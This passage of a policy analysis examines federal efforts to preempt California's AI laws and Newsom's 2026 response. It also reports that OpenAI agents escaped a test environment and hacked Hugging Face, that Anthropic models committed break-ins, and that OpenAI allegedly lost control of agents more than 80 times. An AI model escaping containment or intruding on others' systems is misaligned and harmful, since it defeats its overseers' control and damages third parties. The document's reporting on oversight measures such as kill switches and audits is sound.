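If NTIA imposes the AI condition, California will have good grounds to challenge it. The state could argue that Congress attached no AI condition when it created BEAD in 2021 and that a president cannot add one. The Supreme Court also requires conditions on federal grants to be clear and related to the purpose of the money. It does not allow Congress to coerce states with very large sums, but that would be a weak argument here because $440 million is tiny beside a state budget of more than $300 billion.

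The order addresses part of this objection by requiring NTIA's notice to describe how a "fragmented" set of state AI laws threatens broadband projects and the growth of AI services that need fast networks. The administration could add that NTIA has wide discretion over the leftover money, but it would have to explain how a safety report from OpenAI affects whether a rural household gets a connection. The order's wording also implies that the power may be limited, since it withholds funds only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

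Section 5(b) could expose California to larger losses because it covers every federal agency's discretionary grants, and agencies could use it against a state law that Commerce has not listed. However, it only requires agencies to determine whether they may attach such conditions to their grants, which would depend on the statute authorizing each grant.

### The FCC and the FTC

Of the two regulators, the FCC could do more damage to California's laws, because SB 53 and AB 2013 consist largely of disclosure rules. Section 6 asks the FCC to consider setting national rules on what developers must report and disclose about their AI models, which would override any state rules that conflict with them. If Commerce published its list, the FCC would only have to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a standard. It could open one without the list, but does not appear to have done so.

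The FCC would also need a statute that lets it regulate AI developers, and the order cites none. Courts have sided with states in a similar dispute over net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that the FCC could not bar states from passing net-neutrality rules after the agency had given up its own authority to impose them. In 2022 another appeals court allowed California to enforce its version. The FCC's position on AI seems weaker still, because it has never had authority over AI models.

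The FTC has authority over AI companies because it can act against almost any business that deceives consumers. It missed the March deadline and published a proposed policy statement on July 1, by a vote of 2 to 0. The FTC's release (2026) describes the proposed statement as a response to companies that distort their systems' answers for undisclosed ideological reasons.

The argument is that companies market their systems as accurate and objective, so users expect the systems to aim for accuracy. A company that secretly steers answers toward another goal deceives those users, even if it does so to comply with a state law. A state law that requires this deception conflicts with the FTC Act, and federal law prevails. Mistakes caused by the technology's limits generally do not count as deception.

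The FTC again uses Colorado as its example. Sequeira (2026) noted in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had already repealed the law at the center of the proposal. But the FTC's text refers to the "recently revised" act, so the agency seems to regard the replacement as suspect too. It reasons that developers have an incentive to change an AI system's answers if they may be liable when a customer's use of it produces discriminatory outcomes.

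The proposal also gives companies a disclosure option that weakens the case for preemption. According to an extract in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a company may avoid deceiving users by telling them clearly that its model puts other goals ahead of the ones they would expect. A company could then comply with both Colorado's law and the FTC Act by disclosing that it was following Colorado's law, so a court would have much less reason to find a conflict.

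Critics object that the FTC is regulating speech. *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026), published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says the government "may not install itself as the arbiter of truth". Keith Fentonmiller's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (Techdirt, 2026) complains that the proposal does not identify a single deceived consumer, and cites the Supreme Court's ruling that video games receive full First Amendment protection. The FTC's best reply is that the First Amendment does not protect false advertising, but the agency would then have to show that a particular company had made a false or misleading claim.

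Neither SB 53 nor AB 2013 requires a company to change what its model tells users, so the FTC's theory barely applies to them. The official record still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal at the end of August, and no final version appears to have followed. A final statement would explain how the FTC interprets the law, but a court would have to agree before any state law was overridden.

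### The proposal for Congress

In March, White House advisers published the legislative framework that section 8 required. Axios described the four-page document as "more a list of priorities than a concrete, prescriptive plan". The order had barred them from proposing to override state rules on child safety, AI infrastructure and a state's own use of AI.

Those exemptions apply only to the proposal for Congress. The order does not stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law or Commerce from listing one. SB 243, California's companion-chatbot law, would therefore be safer under the federal statute Trump requested than it is under his order.

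### Interstate commerce and compelled speech

The order accuses states of regulating beyond their borders, which is the administration's most natural argument against SB 53. The law's duties depend on the computing power used to train a model and the company's revenue, not on sales to Californians, so California is in effect setting a rule for the whole American industry.

*National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023) makes this argument hard to win, because SB 53 does not favor Californian companies and a challenger would have to prove an excessive burden. The pork producers lost even though they faced the cost of changing how they housed their animals. SB 53 mostly requires documents and reports, and several leading developers were publishing safety frameworks before any law required it. AB 2013 looks even safer, because it covers only systems that Californians can use.

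Conflicting state laws would give the administration a better case, since the Supreme Court left open how to treat them. But laws in two states that require different reports do not strictly conflict, because a company can write both. The administration would need an example of one state forbidding what California requires, or evidence that the combined cost of compliance is far higher than it now appears.

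The First Amendment is probably the greater danger to California's laws. Courts generally let states require companies to disclose plain facts about their products, but they are stricter when a state makes a company give its views on a controversial subject. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and disinformation. AB 2013 is easier to defend because it requires facts about datasets.

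SB 53 is more open to challenge because it requires large developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk, a subject on which experts disagree. California can reply that the law largely lets companies decide what goes in their safety frameworks and that the disclosures concern product safety. Even if a court rejected that defense, it might strike down only the duty to publish. The incident reports go to a state office and resemble ordinary regulatory filings, and the whistleblower rules do not require companies to publish anything.

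A company would be the natural plaintiff in a free-speech case, but not all companies want such a case. Anthropic has argued that preemption should be "construed narrowly", with any ambiguity resolved in favor of the states. Jung noted this with some disappointment.

### Did the order discourage new state laws?

Tech Policy Press counted 29 states that had enacted AI laws by mid-2026, compared with 39 a year earlier. The order may have frightened legislators, but as many as four of the ten states could have dropped out because Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular legislative sessions only in odd-numbered years. The comparison also starts from an unusually busy year. States enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, over 50 percent more than in 2024, according to figures from the tracking firm MultiState that S&P Global reported. Some legislators may have felt that they had already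 dealt with the most urgent problems, or decided to wait for Congress.

Axios reported that White House officials also lobbied Republican legislators directly to change bills they disliked. That could have reduced the number of new laws even without the order. A count of states also gives a narrow law on deepfakes the same weight as SB 53, so it can fall while the laws become more demanding. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite Trump's warning. A better test of the order's effect would be whether states with more leftover broadband money to lose dropped more of their AI bills.

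## How Newsom and California responded

By December 2026, neither Congress nor the December 2025 order had displaced any California law. The state's leaders had protested in 2025 and regulated more in 2026. They had separate roles. Newsom issued statements and executive orders, the legislature wrote the laws he signed, and Attorney General Rob Bonta, whom voters elect independently of the governor, decided when to sue.

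### Protests against the moratorium

On May 20, 2025, two days before the House passed the moratorium, 35 California legislators, three of them Republicans, wrote to the House leaders of both parties and to the state's congressional delegation. According to the California State Assembly's *Bipartisan Coalition Defends California's Role in Responsible AI Innovation*, they called the ban "reckless, unnecessary, and likely unconstitutional". They based their constitutional argument on *Murphy v. NCAA*, the 2018 case in which the Supreme Court held that Congress could not forbid states from legalizing sports betting. They agreed with the moratorium's supporters that a patchwork of state rules was undesirable, and said they would support targeted federal regulation of high-risk AI.

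Newsom attacked the moratorium on June 17, when he released the expert report he had commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. He accused Trump of "dismantling laws protecting public safety". The Governor of California's *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025) gave the state's ban on AI-generated child pornography as an example of such a law. That was a poor example, because the House had exempted laws with criminal penalties and California's ban is a criminal law. Cruz later counted Newsom among the moratorium's opponents, but a Democratic governor had little influence over the Republican senators whose votes decided the matter.

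### Newsom's reply to the December 2025 order

On the day Trump signed the order, Newsom said that the president and David Sacks, the venture capitalist advising him on AI, "aren't making policy — they're running a con". *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (Governor of California) accuses Trump of trying to enrich himself and his associates but names no payment, investment or deal. KQED's *Trump's AI Order Provokes Pushback from California Officials and Consumer Advocates* (2025) reported that Andreessen Horowitz was among the companies that had spent tens of millions of dollars to block or weaken action in Congress. That spending is evidence of heavy lobbying, but it does not show that Trump or Sacks profited from the order. Without specifics, the charge is a political attack that nobody can check.

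The economic figures are easier to check. According to Newsom's statement, California had 33 of the world's top 50 private AI companies (32 in his other documents). The statement also said that the Bay Area received 51 percent of American AI start-up funding on Carta, a platform many start-ups use to manage their shares, between mid-2024 and mid-2025, and that California had 15.7 percent of the country's AI job postings in 2024. The job postings figure is less impressive than it sounds, since about 12 percent of Americans live in the state.

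Newsom offered these numbers as proof that a state can regulate AI and still prosper. They show that California was prospering before its main AI laws (SB 53, AB 2013 and most of SB 243) took effect on January 1, 2026, so we can't use them to judge whether those laws drive companies away.

Newsom also claimed that the administration and Republicans in Congress were incapable of passing "even the most basic consumer protections" for AI, and that giving them sole control would mean no safeguards. The first claim was close to true, since Congress had passed no general AI statute. But in May 2025 Trump had signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexually explicit deepfakes of real people without their consent. The second claim was a debatable prediction, because federal consumer protection law already applied to AI companies.

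On the merits, the administration relied on the order's argument for a single national standard. Collin McCune, who runs government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, said the order "creates space for builders to focus on innovation while Congress finishes the job". His view implies that the lack of federal rules was temporary. A year later, Congress had still not enacted a national standard, which favors Newsom on this point.

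Bonta was more cautious than the governor. His office had sued the administration 49 times that year, but he told reporters it was too early to decide on a case about AI: "we don't sue until there's action that we can take". The Commerce Department's list of objectionable state laws, which would have given him a clearer target, never appeared. State Senator Josh Becker, a co-author of SB 243, worried that companies would not know which parts of that law the order threatened. In his office's statement, *California State Senator Becker 'Slams' President Trump's Executive Order* (2025), he said the federal government should adopt California's rules "rather than attack" them.

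### New orders and laws in 2026

Newsom's first AI order of 2026, signed on March 30, required state agencies to make sure that the AI they buy and use protects civil rights, civil liberties and privacy, according to a recital in a later order, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The March order carried little legal risk for California because Trump had told his advisers not to seek preemption of a state's own use of AI, and the dormant Commerce Clause generally does not restrict a state acting as a customer. In May Newsom signed another order, on preparing workers and businesses for disruption by AI.

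In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic also disclosed break-ins by its own models. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) describes public alarm that grew further in September, when a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned that the technology could "kill all humans".

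Newsom signed two laws on outside review of AI that month. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a system to certify independent verification organizations, private bodies with the expertise to examine AI models for safety risks and recommend fixes. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of auditors who check whether AI systems comply with state law, and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The two laws help establish a profession of outside reviewers, but in his next order Newsom treated compulsory review of frontier developers as a change California had yet to make.

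That order, signed on September 18, gave the Government Operations Agency until May 1, 2027, to publish the application rules for verification organizations and until December 1, 2027, to complete another set of preparatory requirements. It also asked the agency for advice, by mid-November, on four possible changes to state law:

- placing verification organizations inside the laboratories of large frontier developers
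- having outsiders verify the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies must file
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular outside checks that it works
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover more losses of control

The last item addresses a gap in SB 53's reporting rules, which mostly cover harm that has already happened. An AI system could break out of a test and hack another company without clearly triggering a report.

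On September 30 Newsom signed a larger group of bills, described in the Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). Employers may no longer rely only on AI to discipline or fire someone, and they must say when an AI system has caused a mass layoff. They may not use surveillance tools in workplace bathrooms. Other bills protect doctors' right to overrule AI tools, prohibit the removal of digital watermarks, and require gene synthesis companies to verify their customers. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the state's labor federation, praised four of the bills and said that unions would keep pushing for more.

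One of the health measures may be easier for the Justice Department to challenge than SB 53. It requires companies that make software for clinical decisions to make reasonable efforts to limit known or foreseeable bias in its use. Depending on its wording, that rule might be open to the equal-protection argument that the department made against Colorado.

Newsom also signed an order that day declaring that artificial intelligence would be called "Artificial Intelligence" in California. The order regulated nothing and seems to have been aimed at the White House, since Newsom's accompanying remark was that "super intelligence is clearly not coming from the White House."

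### The suit against OpenAI

On November 16 Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports his allegation that about 700 agents took part in the intrusion, which lasted roughly two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models, tested them in an environment it knew to be flawed, and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. The complaint adds that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing; it had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents.

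OpenAI disputes the picture these allegations give. Its spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The spokesman also pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published since July. Hugging Face found that the intruders had reached five customer datasets and no other customer-facing models or applications, so the state will have to persuade the court that the danger was much greater than the damage.

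Bonta is relying on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on the state's public nuisance rules. Both are old, general parts of state law that aren't specific to AI. The moratorium and the White House's March 2026 framework would both have left such laws in force, so California could probably have brought much of this case even if Trump had got the preemption he wanted.

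The suit asks for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and court orders that would change how OpenAI tests its models. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would total $400,000. They could be far larger if it counted every customer who had relied on a misleading promise about safety. The orders would probably matter more than the penalties to a company of OpenAI's size.

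### The recommendations of November 18

Two days after Bonta sued, Newsom released the advice he had requested in September. The Government Operations Agency wrote it after consulting the state's emergency office and four outside experts: Alondra Nelson, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; Rob Reich of Stanford; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins; and Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter executive. The advice would change SB 53's approach considerably.

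| Subject | SB 53 | November 2026 recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Each large developer writes its own framework | The state sets minimum standards for all AI developers |
| Outside testing | Large developers describe the role of any outside evaluators | Licensed auditors test models during training, development and deployment |
| Critical incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Report within 48 hours instead of 15 days, with more kinds of incident covered |
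| Whistleblowers | Covers employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents | Adds contractors and former employees |
| Emergency shutdown | No state power | Developers show that they can shut a model down, and the state may order them to |
| AI that designs AI | Large developers summarize risks from internal use | Developers disclose the computing power they use for it, and the state may cap it |

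Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) gives the reasoning behind several of these proposals. The state would use the shutdown power if a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong. It would also license auditors and could revoke the license of any that lacked independence or expertise. It might also assign auditors to companies, because an auditor that depends on a company for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. A surcharge on audit fees would help pay for CalCompute, a planned public computing service.

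The final row of the table concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) warns that humans could lose sight of, and control over, how the technology develops. It describes the proposal as a "power to cap" the practice. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who praised the report, said it included a ban. Unlike a ban, a power to cap would require a future official to decide when to use it and how low to set the limit.

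If California adopts these ideas, its laws will be harder to defend. An order to shut down a model could cut off users in every state, and a cap on AI research would delay a company's products everywhere. Both would burden interstate commerce far more than SB 53's paperwork does. The state could answer that the local benefit of preventing a catastrophe is also much greater. Congress could still override much of the plan. The FRONTIER Act, the preemption bill introduced in July, would have barred new state obligations on auditing and incident reporting, although the sponsors' list of preempted subjects did not include shutdown powers.

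The recommendations have no legal force without legislation, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. His successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to work quickly with the legislature on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority", which covers only part of the report. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), a summary of the governor's own releases, quotes only supporters, but some wanted more than a report. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, urged Newsom to call a special legislative session or use his existing powers. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, called on him and the legislature to act now.

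The new legislature could receive bills from December 7. That day, Washenko (2026) reported on the Assure Act in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*. The act would also extend the state's AI rules to more companies and to model development.

### Federal oversight in June 2026

When Newsom released the November report, he said that Trump "leaves AI regulation up to the companies themselves". The federal government's actions five months earlier contradict him. In June an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which it could not restore until July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.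 Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

Forcing a company to withdraw its best products is a stronger intervention than anything SB 53 allows. It is also hard to reconcile with the administration's complaint that state disclosure rules burden the industry.

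A better argument available to Newsom was that nobody outside the government could tell what the federal rules were. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Companies cannot plan around unpublished standards, and the public cannot judge whether officials apply them fairly. The framework also concentrates on the weeks before a release, whereas the Hugging Face attack came from experimental models still in testing. The November recommendations would cover training and development too. Washington had intervened, but it had not set public, binding rules for the stage at which the summer's incidents occurred.

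### A middle course or a change of mind

Newsom's record up to the summer of 2026 suggests that he wanted some regulation but not too much. He vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed the narrower SB 53 a year later. In October 2025 he signed SB 243 but vetoed a stricter bill on children's use of companion chatbots, and he vetoed a bill to restrict automated decisions by employers. He has consistently said that safety and economic growth are compatible. Even the November report can be read as consistent with this record, because he complained in his 2024 veto message that SB 1047 ignored smaller models, and the report proposes minimum standards for every developer.

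But a kill switch was among the ideas in SB 1047, as Kuang points out when he calls the September order a "change of tune". The larger change is in who decides what is safe. SB 53 leaves that largely to the companies, whereas under the November proposals the state would write the standards and could switch off a model or restrict research. This goes well beyond adjusting a middle position, and Newsom asked for it only after the incidents became public.

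Newsom's ambitions may also have played a part. He is widely expected to run for president in 2028, and he promoted the report in Washington two weeks after elections in which AI had become a national issue. Walters (2026), in *Artificial intelligence fears and profits play yin-and-yang roles in California politics*, cites an NBC poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Walters adds that California's budget depends on the proceeds of AI stocks, which gives any governor a reason not to frighten the industry away.

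The incidents explain the content of the proposals better than the campaign does. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53 that the Carnegie Endowment published eight days before Newsom's report, identified much the same gaps: too little capacity for outside evaluation, too little information about serious incidents, and no answer to recursive self-improvement. The agreement is not fully independent evidence, because Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led Newsom's 2025 expert report, also worked on the Carnegie guide. He has since become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer and, in that role, welcomed the November recommendations. Still, people who were not running for office had reached similar conclusions. Ambition better explains the insults and the choice of Washington as the venue.

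Advocates of strict AI laws and investors such as Andreessen Horowitz have both criticized Newsom. The advocates were disappointed by his 2024 veto, and some now fear that his change of mind will have produced only a report by the time he leaves office. The investors want states to leave AI regulation to Congress. OpenAI objected to Bonta's suit but said it would work with his office on safety standards for the whole industry.

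Californians are divided on who should regulate AI. Carnegie California (2025) examined how residents saw AI in their work, in what it described as the broadest AI survey of Californians yet. In a separate poll, DHM Research's *Californians are using AI at work but still doubt its payoff*, 42 percent wanted California to lead on AI regulation even if its rules differed from federal ones, while 38 percent preferred national rules to avoid a patchwork. Demand for guardrails crossed party lines. Newsom can therefore count on wide support for regulating AI, but his insistence that California do the regulating lacks majority support in the state.
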